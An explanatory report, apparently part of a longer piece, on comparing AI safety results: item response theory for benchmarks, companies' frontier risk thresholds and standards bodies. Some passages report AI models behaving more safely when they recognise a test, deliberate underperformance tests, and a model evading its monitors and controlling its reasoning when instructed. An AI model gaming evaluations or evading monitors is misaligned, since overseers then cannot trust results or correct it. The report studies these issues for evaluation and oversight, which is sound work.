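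Item response theory (IRT) makes this adjustment precise by estimating the difficulty of each question separately from the ability of each test-taker. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a system responds safely to a prompt is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

- *θ* (theta) is the system's position on whatever the test measures. For a test that rewards refusals, that may be strictness more than safety in any broader sense.
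- *b* is the prompt's difficulty, the position at which a system has a 50% chance of responding safely. A plain request for bomb instructions would have a low *b*, and a well-disguised one a high *b*.
- *a* is the prompt's discrimination, or how sharply it separates safer systems from less safe ones.

If a prompt has *b* = 1 and *a* = 1.5, systems at *θ* = 0, 1 and 2 would respond safely 18%, 50% and 82% of the time. If *a* were only 0.3, the figures would be 43%, 50% and 57%, and responses to the prompt would be weak evidence of which system was safer.

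Adding 1 to every *θ* and every *b* leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, so each test has its own arbitrary zero point. The tester uses anchor items to align the two scales. If the anchors have an average difficulty of 0.2 in the 2025 results and −0.3 in the 2026 results, the tester adds 0.5 to every 2026 value of *θ* and *b*. This assumes that both scales use the same units, which the tester can check by comparing the anchors' discrimination values across the two years.

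Leaked anchors are a bigger problem when testing AI than when testing people. If anchors leak into training data, new systems will do well on them. The tester will conclude that the new systems are safer and will overestimate the difficulty of the unleaked prompts, on which those systems do worse. Adjusting for this supposed difficulty then raises the grades of the systems that were trained on the leaked anchors.

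Unlike examination boards, AI testers can run the 2025 and 2026 tests on an identical subject, because a copy of an open-weight model never changes. Any change in the model's score beyond chance reflects the test or the judge. MLCommons could make this comparison for AILuminate's ratio if it kept an old reference system alongside the new one.

### Does one scale fit safety?

Researchers have begun to apply IRT to safety benchmarks, so far mostly to shorten and check them. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* that when testers save money by using only some of a benchmark's questions, the average score depends on how hard those questions are. IRT can correct for this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that they could estimate a model's scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from about ten prompts chosen to suit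 that model, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost.

The theory also explains why saturated tests, which nearly every system passes, need so many prompts to tell systems apart. The information a prompt gives about a system is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is highest when the system has an even chance of responding safely. When that chance is 99%, the prompt gives only about a twenty-fifth as much information.

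IRT can also help catch a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Such a model may pass hard prompts but fail easy ones, a pattern that makes examiners suspect cheating. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extra cautious during a test, either in one category of harm or after a trigger phrase. Their check caught 90% and 97% of these cases respectively, but it also flagged 10% of ordinary models. It caught only 35% of models that were cautious on every prompt, because those looked like ordinary strict models. Adding a comparison with each model's earlier results raised detection to at least 94% for every type. A model trained to hide the change might be harder to catch than one following an instruction.

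In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) question the whole approach because AI benchmark data often looks different from human test data. Examination boards usually have thousands of test-takers, while AI researchers have a few hundred models at most, many of them closely related. This can make the estimates unstable. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, the 25 AdvBench prompts with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. A statistical correction raised the figure to 68%.

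A single *θ* also makes sense only if the test measures one thing. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt at a standard, shows the difficulty. Developers were each reporting their own narrow selection of tests, so *HELM Safety* combined five existing benchmarks, ran them on 24 models and reported a single average score for each model.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited a later release with 81 models. Four of the five benchmarks seemed to measure whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of those, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, too high to separate most models. Only HarmBench, with an average of 67%, still showed clear differences between models.

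The researchers then hid a fifth of the HarmBench results and tried to predict them. The best prediction error (lower is better) was 0.322 with one scale for all prompts, and 0.258 with separate scales for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text. The copyright prompts stood out most, probably because reproducing a text depends on whether the model memorised it as well as whether it refuses. Even without them, two scales predicted slightly better than one.

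This can affect comparisons between vendors. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated ability. When they estimated ability on a single scale, the two companies' models performed differently on 13 of 398 prompts. When they used three scales, only one such prompt remained. The groups were small, with 21 and 11 models, and using separate scales may have hidden some real differences between the companies. But the result suggests that a test's mix of prompts can favour one vendor over another of similar strictness.

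Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that no single score could capture models' results on eight benchmarks. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, fit the results better and together explained 77% of the variation between models. AILuminate's overall grade averages results on weapons, libel and missing disclaimers, and there is little reason to expect these to fit a single scale any better. Its grades for individual hazards are easier to interpret, but each depends on only 1,000 prompts and so has a wider margin of error.

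### Grading companies instead of systems

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, most recently the Summer 2026 edition. In the index, experts grade companies on their safety practices, whereas AILuminate grades how a particular system responds to prompts.

An expert can consider things that prompts can't test, such as whether a company has a plan for a model that turns out to be dangerous. But the experts' cut scores are unwritten, and two experts can grade the same policy differently. Anyone with the violation counts can recalculate an AILuminate grade.

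A company's grade and its chatbot's grade can easily disagree. A chatbot from a company with careful policies might get a lower AILuminate grade than one from a company that publishes almost nothing about its practices. One company can also have several AILuminate grades, as Mistral did with and without its filter. A buyer choosing a chatbot needs the grade for the configuration they would use, while the company's grade is more relevant to whether its next model will also be safe.

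## Do AI companies' own safety levels mean the same thing?

AI companies' own safety levels don't mean the same thing, even when two companies use the same word. OpenAI reserves "Critical" for the higher of its two levels, while Google uses "critical" for every level at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. By that definition, Google's critical levels resemble OpenAI's lower level, "High", which covers abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

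The levels come from policies that companies publish about their most dangerous models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All 12 describe safeguards for released models. Nine set capability thresholds, which are abilities that would create a severe risk and require stronger protection, and eight state when they would halt development. The policies have similar parts, but the companies define their thresholds separately.

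### Three policies and their vocabulary

| Company and version | Names of the levels | What follows when a model reaches one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Thresholds described in words; "ASL" only for protections now in use | ASL-3 protections for the first weapons threshold, and the same protections over more uses for the second |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High, Critical | High: safeguards before release and security during development. Critical: safeguards during development too |
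| Google, April 2026 | Critical Capability Levels, Tracked Capability Levels | An internal body must approve a documented safety case before wide release |

The last entry is based on a summary by ConductAtlas. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Anthropic has twice changed the meaning of its best-known safety label, "ASL-3". In 2023, the label could describe either a model or the safeguards around it. From October 2024, it described only safeguards. Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has used the label only for protections on existing models, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future ones. It now wants developers of more dangerous models to make a strong argument that they have contained the risk.

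The rewrite also weakened a promise. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original version of the policy as a commitment to pause if adequate protections weren't ready. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if its competitors don't.

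OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under the previous version, OpenAI had also rated models "medium", including o1-preview. OpenAI dropped persuasion because it decided the risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that reasoning unconvincing. OpenAI has since returned to the topic in a second policy, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Anyone who says an OpenAI model has reached a certain level therefore also has to say which policy they mean.

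In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added tracked levels in some domains and merged the misalignment and AI research risk areas.

### The biological thresholds side by side

The OpenAI and Google wording below is as METR quoted it in December 2025, and Google's is from the version before the current one. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

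| Level | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with what | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated | Anthropic's analysis, with no tests fixed in advance |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Design and use a new weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists | The best AI models of 2023 | As above |
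| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | OpenAI's capability tests |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or have the model complete the whole laboratory process itself | Not stated | As above |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI | Early-warning tests and a broader assessment |

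Anthropic's first threshold closely resembles OpenAI's High, but each is easier to reach in one respect. Anthropic requires only that the model "significantly help", while OpenAI's wording requires the model to enable something. If a student could make a weapon in a year alone but in four months with the model, the model has helped significantly but arguably hasn't enabled anything. However, Anthropic counts only weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, while OpenAI's threshold covers "known" threats without specifying a scale. A model that helped novices make a poison capable of killing a few people might reach High at OpenAI and no threshold at Anthropic.

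Anthropic's own wording has also changed. Its 2025 threshold, CBRN-3, included radiological and nuclear weapons and didn't mention catastrophic damage. The same model could cross that threshold but not the 2026 one.

Google's threshold depends on expected harm, so a model could reach it by giving many people a little help. For example, if 1,000 people each wanted to carry out an attack that would kill 10,000, and a model raised each person's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, the expected number of extra attacks would be 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1, and the expected number of extra deaths would be 1,000. Google might well count that as severe.

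The same word can also mean different levels of risk at different companies. On Microsoft's scale of low, medium, high and critical, a model is critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to make and use a known weapon. OpenAI would rate the same model High, because its Critical level requires a model to either enable an expert to create a new threat or do all the work itself.

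### The hacking thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares its member companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. It found two common ideas. One is a model that significantly helps people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is a model that can carry out a whole attack by itself. The companies turn these ideas into quite different tests:

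| Company | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | Discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Other publicly available research and tools |
| Anthropic, before its rewrite | Not stated | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Not stated |
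| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Not stated | Carry out high-impact attacks, with additional expected harm at severe scale | Not stated |
| Meta, first outcome | Nobody, since the attack is automated | Break into a company-sized network protected by best practice | What could happen without the AI |
| OpenAI, Critical | Nobody, since the model works alone | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and execute new kinds of attack from a general goal | Not stated |

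OpenAI's row comes from the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and Meta's baseline comes from METR. Anthropic rewrote its policy 11 days after the Forum published the report, and the current version has no hacking threshold. Claude Fable 5 can therefore have strict hacking filters without a corresponding level, and the missing level doesn't mean Anthropic found no danger.

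Meta's threshold is what the Forum calls an outcome threshold, which describes an attack and how much AI contributes to it. The others are capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A model that broke into one fully patched corporate network by itself, using known methods, would produce Meta's first outcome but wouldn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires either unknown flaws in many systems or a new strategy.

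Amazon's threshold gets harder to reach as the market improves, because its baseline is whatever tools are publicly available at the time. Suppose a moderately skilled hacker has a 2% chance of finding a valuable flaw with the tools of 2021, an 8% chance with today's public tools and a 10% chance with a new model. The model multiplies the chance by five against a baseline fixed in 2021, like the one OpenAI uses for biology, but raises it by only a quarter against Amazon's baseline. If both companies counted a doubling as significant, the model would reach the level only under the fixed baseline.

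But the companies haven't agreed on what counts as significant. The Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement, and that this may make it hard to compare safety benchmarks across organisations. It also found little agreement on which security practices make a target "well protected". It notes that the thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally leave out skilled, well-funded groups, which could do the most damage.

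None of the five definitions includes a pass mark. OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra through automated tests and expert-led testing. Astra scored 100% on an automated test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some answers had leaked into the training data. It therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the expert-led testing, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. This is strong evidence that Astra is dangerous without safeguards, but another company would have to decide for itself whether two such targets count as "many".

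### Danger found and protection owed

A higher safety level doesn't mean a safer system, because the level records a dangerous ability that a company has found or can't rule out, and the protection that ability requires. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for hacking and Astra Critical, which is a higher level. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for hacking, Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra 91.5%. A buyer who took "Critical" to mean weaker safeguards would have been wrong about these refusals, but Astra isn't necessarily safer, since a single failure by Astra might do far more damage than one by Sol. Some of Astra's safeguards had also become less reliable. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that the company's monitors read, and that it sometimes evaded those monitors when instructed to.

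OpenAI's Critical level doesn't prevent a release. The company announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. In between, it delayed parts of the model's development, tightened the isolation of its research computers and extended its monitoring, which it estimated to need roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It then judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier review, objected that the framework's sections on safeguards are a weak commitment because they mostly don't state how sure the company has to be.

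Anthropic's duty is more concrete but refers to the company's own past work. The filters in its ASL-3 protections must be at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", an earlier set of filters. This requirement keeps Anthropic's filters from becoming weaker than that earlier set, but it doesn't show whether they are stronger than Google's. Evidence about actual strength appears in other documents. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that the company had met its goal of having an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters that was at least as good as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Better testing should lead to better filters, but it doesn't measure how hard the filters are to break.

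A threshold need not apply to a particular model. A company can meet Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research if it observes or expects a doubling of the rate of progress and automation is a plausible cause. If the normal rate is a ninefold gain in a year, doubling it means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hadn't met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) pointed out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true. A table of models and their levels would leave out the result in the filing.

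### Astra and Argon

Two models from September 2026 show how little the levels help readers compare models directly. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, but initially withheld it from the general public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI's Critical level has no official equivalent at Google, so one company's levels can't be converted into the other's, but both companies treated their model as too capable to open fully to everyone.

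Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against both critical and tracked levels. The safeguards it covers match OpenAI's almost item by item:

| Stage | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Refusal training, with broader refusals for accounts that look risky | Safety measures in model training |
| While the model works | Filters, plus monitors that can stop unauthorised actions | Safeguards and interventions during use, plus monitoring of the model's actions |
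| Afterwards | Detection of misuse and disruption of attackers | Monitoring and enforcement against accounts |
| Trusted users | A group of testers, then the Daybreak Blue programme | The Fairwind programme |
| Outside checks | External attempts to find jailbreaks | Independent external safety testing |
| Hidden abilities | Tests of whether the model can underperform on purpose without being caught | Tests for awareness of being evaluated and for deliberate underperformance |

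A buyer can see from the table that both companies use more than one safeguard, but not which model is harder to misuse, because two filters under the same heading may differ enormously in strength. OpenAI's 91.5% doesn't show which is harder to misuse either, because the company chose the requests and attacks used in the test.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some safeguards also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* reported in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that making it wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk.

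Anthropic's policy works the other way round, with stricter promises when rivals are behind or behaving well. The promises to delay cover only models that cross its threshold for automated research, while the promise to match a better safeguard has no such limit:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
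- If all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

That doesn't cover the case in which rivals are close behind and careless. Anthropic writes that it would still strongly consider pausing then, but it doesn't promise to. If it goes ahead mainly because its models add little to the risk that others already create, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve. These clauses are more than hypothetical after the November filing, because the first also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop".

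Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. This is a serious argument because an attacker can choose the weakest system on the market. But the company that wants to release a model also judges whether its rivals are careless, often with little information about their safeguards. If one company relaxes its safeguards, the next can use that as a reason to relax its own. As a result, two models released a year apart by the same company can carry the same label but have different protections because another company changed its behaviour in between.

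Google's policy also depends on what other companies do, though less heavily. According to ConductAtlas, Google acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them widely.

### Why the scales stay separate

The companies defend flexible definitions more than they defend separate scales, but flexible definitions lead to separate scales. Anthropic argues that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests should show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. In 2025 it also dropped a plan to define each new level in advance, because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". For example, a model might be expert at hacking and mediocre at biology, and a single number would hide that. Microsoft likewise prefers qualitative thresholds while the science is still developing. Adopting a shared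 scale too early could commit every company to a bad test.

Critics mostly accept that the science is immature, but object to companies judging their own systems. The Michael Dukakis Institute praised OpenAI for disclosing facts against its own interest, but wrote that OpenAI sets the "Critical" threshold, owns the scale and does the assessment. The institute wants a public registry of the systems that have crossed important thresholds, listing the supporting tests, the tools each system can use and the safeguards it needs. A review of Google's policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new tracked levels but criticised the continued reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

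The registry would be useful even without a common scale, because readers could compare the evidence and ignore the labels. The critics also have a stronger case than the companies on the baseline year, because uncertainty about the right threshold doesn't justify each company measuring from a different year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could keep their own levels and still report what the same novices achieved with the same 2021 tools, with public AI models and with the new model.

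Anthropic goes further than its critics in acknowledging that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and in concluding that third parties should ultimately decide which developers have to make a safety argument and which arguments are good enough.

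## What common measures are standards bodies writing?

Standards bodies have written a good deal about how companies should manage AI and, more recently, how to test it, but almost nothing about how well a system must do on a test. A buyer can already ask a vendor for a certificate of compliance with an international standard, but the certificate won't show whether the vendor's chatbot is stricter or harder to break than a rival's.

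Standards come in at least four kinds, and fire doors have all of them. A vocabulary standard defines "fire door". A management standard covers how the factory checks its work and corrects mistakes, though a well-managed factory can still make a door that burns through in five minutes. A test-method standard describes the furnace, how fast it heats up and what counts as a failure. A performance standard requires the door to hold for, say, 30 minutes. Comparing two doors requires the test method, and setting a minimum requires the performance level as well.

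The main documents on AI fall mostly into the middle two kinds:

| Document | Kind | Stage | What it fixes | What it leaves to the company or tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Vocabulary | Published 2022 | Definitions of AI terms | All testing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management process | Published 2023 | Duties such as risk assessment and internal audit | Prompts, judge, reporting of results, pass mark |
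| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Test method | Published 2025 | How to apply software-testing practice to AI | Prompts, judge, pass mark |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Test method | Draft, January 2026 | Recommended steps for running and reporting automated benchmarks | Choice of benchmark and judge, pass mark |
| CEN-CENELEC prEN 18286 | Management process | Draft, public comment from October 2025 | Quality management under the EU's AI Act | Prompts, judge, pass mark |
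| ETSI EN 304 223 | Management process, for security | Published December 2025 | 13 security principles | Prompts, judge, pass mark |
| AI institutes' joint tests | Test method | Trial exercises | Shared prompts, languages and kinds of harm | Pass mark |

None of these sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum refusal rate. The closest things to a performance level are AILuminate's grades and FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, both from nonprofits. The US government may be applying a performance level it hasn't published. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers can't design systems to meet those criteria, and buyers can't include them in contracts.

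### One certificate, opposite refusals

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write their AI standards in a joint subcommittee called JTC 1/SC 42. National standards bodies vote there, and companies contribute experts. OpenAI reports in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it takes part.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the company. But the company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the auditor mainly checks that it has a working process for applying them. A company could decide that its chatbot should answer nearly everything, document its reasons and still be certified.

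Amazon's cloud division and Anthropic had both obtained this certification by January 2025. In May 2026, Amazon's Nova Pro refused 1% of RefusalBench's dual-use protein requests, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 100%. The certificate can be good evidence that someone at the company is responsible for dealing with a reported jailbreak, but it doesn't show which requests the company has its models refuse.

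The 42119 series is more relevant to comparisons because it covers testing. Part 2 adapts software-testing standards to AI. It is a technical specification, a type of document ISO uses for subjects that are still developing. When Part 2 came out in 2025, SC 42 was still drafting parts on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and on text systems that respond to prompts. Those parts could standardize some of the choices that make attack success rates incomparable, such as how to count repeated tries and how to report a judge's errors. They would be much less useful if they only required testers to document their choices.

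The terms that standards define also need careful reading. ISO/IEC 22989 defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance whatever the circumstances, which would include a translation tool's ability to cope with spelling mistakes. A vendor could truthfully call a chatbot robust in this sense even if it was easy to jailbreak.

### NIST and the European bodies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes voluntary guidance. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework belongs with the management standards. The draft AI 800-2 covers method in more detail, including practices for choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the uncertainty, but two testers could follow all of it and still choose different benchmarks.

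NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models itself. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it used as a reference. CAISI didn't set a passing score. A buyer hardly needs one when the gap is that large, but a model that complied with 15% would be harder to judge.

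The European committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is writing standards to support the AI Act. Its drafts cover quality management, risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They apply to systems the Act calls high-risk, such as recruitment software, rather than to general-purpose chatbots as such. Because the same standard has to suit systems as different as recruitment tools and exam-marking software, it is unlikely to set a jailbreak rate for them.

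ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, has published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The requirements cover a system from design to the end of its life. Developers must test a system's security before release, but the requirements set no minimum score.

The Appia Foundation, a new industry body that OpenAI helped found and the Linux Foundation hosts, may supply some of the missing detail. It aims to turn international standards into practical assessment criteria. OpenAI also wants evaluations to disclose the system tested, its tools, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. Readers could then see why two results differ, which is necessary for comparing them, but the disclosures alone wouldn't make the results comparable.

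### How a benchmark becomes a standard

MLCommons can change AILuminate at any time, but an ISO standard needs the agreement of many countries. Work on a standard starts only if two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve the proposal and, in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of them provide experts. Drafts, comments and further votes follow. The whole process often takes about three years, by which time most of the models in a benchmark's first results will no longer be on the market.

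In 2024, MLCommons agreed to work on common safety tests with the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's government set up in 2023 to develop AI testing tools. The two have since collaborated on a Chinese version of AILuminate. AI Verify has also mapped its own testing framework to ISO/IEC 42001. MLCommons has no vote of its own in ISO, but Singapore does. A benchmark can therefore enter the ISO system either through a company that offers its results as evidence in a management audit or through Singapore's experts, who can bring the method into the drafting of the 42119 series.

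An ISO standard could include only part of a benchmark like AILuminate, because ISO publishes its standards and AILuminate depends on secret prompts and a secret judge. The standard could specify the number of prompts per hazard, the human checks on the judge and the form of the report. Whoever runs the test would have to keep the prompts secret, so two laboratories could follow the standard exactly and still give the same chatbot different grades. Other industries deal with this problem by accrediting laboratories and sending them identical samples to see whether their results agree. For AI, a copy of an open-weight model could serve as the sample.

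### When several institutes run the same test

Measurement specialists distinguish repeatability, the agreement between results when one laboratory repeats a test, from reproducibility, the agreement between different laboratories. If *s*_r is the standard deviation within a laboratory and *s*_L the standard deviation between laboratories, the reproducibility standard deviation is:

*s*_R = √(*s*_r² + *s*_L²)

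Two results from different laboratories should then differ by less than about 2.8 × *s*_R in 95% of cases. Suppose a jailbreak test has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between repeated runs within a laboratory and 6 points between laboratories. Then *s*_R is 6.3, and two laboratories could report rates 15 points apart for an identical system. Within one laboratory, a difference of more than about 6 points would be unusual. A buyer comparing vendor X's result from one laboratory with vendor Y's from another would need to know *s*_R, which vendors don't publish.

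Governments' AI institutes are well placed to measure safety because they have formed an international network and have run joint tests since 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a joint test led by Singapore's institute, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and tested models' safeguards in five categories of harm. Safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest, especially outside English.

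The institutes also compared an automated judge with human experts and found material disagreement in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. This is direct evidence that using the same prompts and the same judge doesn't guarantee the same measurement. If a judge misses more harmful answers in Telugu than in English, a system that is equally unsafe in both will look safer in Telugu. The comparison is weaker evidence about reproducibility in the strict sense, which concerns whether two laboratories repeating the whole test would get the same result.

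Translation can also change the test. A translated prompt may sound unnatural or lose part of its meaning, and some harms have no English equivalent. In another Singapore exercise, more than 350 people from nine Asian countries got language models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. This shows the models had blind spots, but without the number of attempts, readers can't calculate a rate or compare the results with those in English.

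Most safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and tests for dangerous hacking and weapons knowledge are concentrated in English. The Frontier Model Forum suggests full testing for priority languages, basic testing for more, and a minimum level of safety for those with little available text. It wants attack tests to cover more languages than ordinary tests do, since an attacker can use a language that hardly any customer speaks. It also asks testers to validate the judge separately in each language and to report results by language, kind of harm and disagreement between raters, rather than combining them into one score.

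It is unclear whether safeguards weaken in languages other than English because of the model, the filters or both. To find out, testers would have to test the bare model and the finished product separately, and a standard that specified only one of these tests would leave the question open.

### The companies' own standards authority

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

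The chiefs of the three companies had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI earlier in the year. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* found that all three chiefs wanted independent testing before release and a single body to set standards and certify compliance, though they differed on how much power the federal government should have. According to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies first sought a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

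The fullest account of SAFA's planned work is 李's article *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. According to the article, SAFA would set criteria for which models need an evaluation, support third-party tests before release, write rules for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their voluntary safety promises, and accredit auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI, which some members thought had too few resources. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round.

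Most of this work covers management processes and test methods. Accreditation for auditors could make results from different companies easier to compare, if the auditors all had to use the same tests. The reported plan does not commit SAFA to a pass mark.

SAFA is modeled on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves its rules. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel members. As reported, however, SAFA would have no government supervisor, and its enforcement powers are undefined, so a company that disliked a result might be able to leave.

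### OpenAI's common limits

OpenAI has made two proposals for shared standards, both concerning procedure. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, calls for linked national and international standards, with common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. The system would work through the AI safety institutes, with CAISI as the hub, according to Curi (2026) in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*. A week later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

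In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something closer to a threshold. Developers would agree on "common limits" and would not train past one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. The limits would depend on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other measurements. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th token (a word or piece of a word) in a text of *N* tokens, then:

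log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ

Lower values are better. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.69 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70.

The formula averages over tokens, and companies cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the sum in the formula is 900 for both. One company's software splits the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other's into 1,500. The models' log-perplexities are then 0.75 and 0.60, and only the second has crossed a limit of 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warned that this would affect Anthropic, which uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion,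 but the companies would still need a common text that none of their models had seen in training.

A harder problem is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity in OpenAI's figures, though they are almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from later training, which a limit on perplexity alone would have missed.

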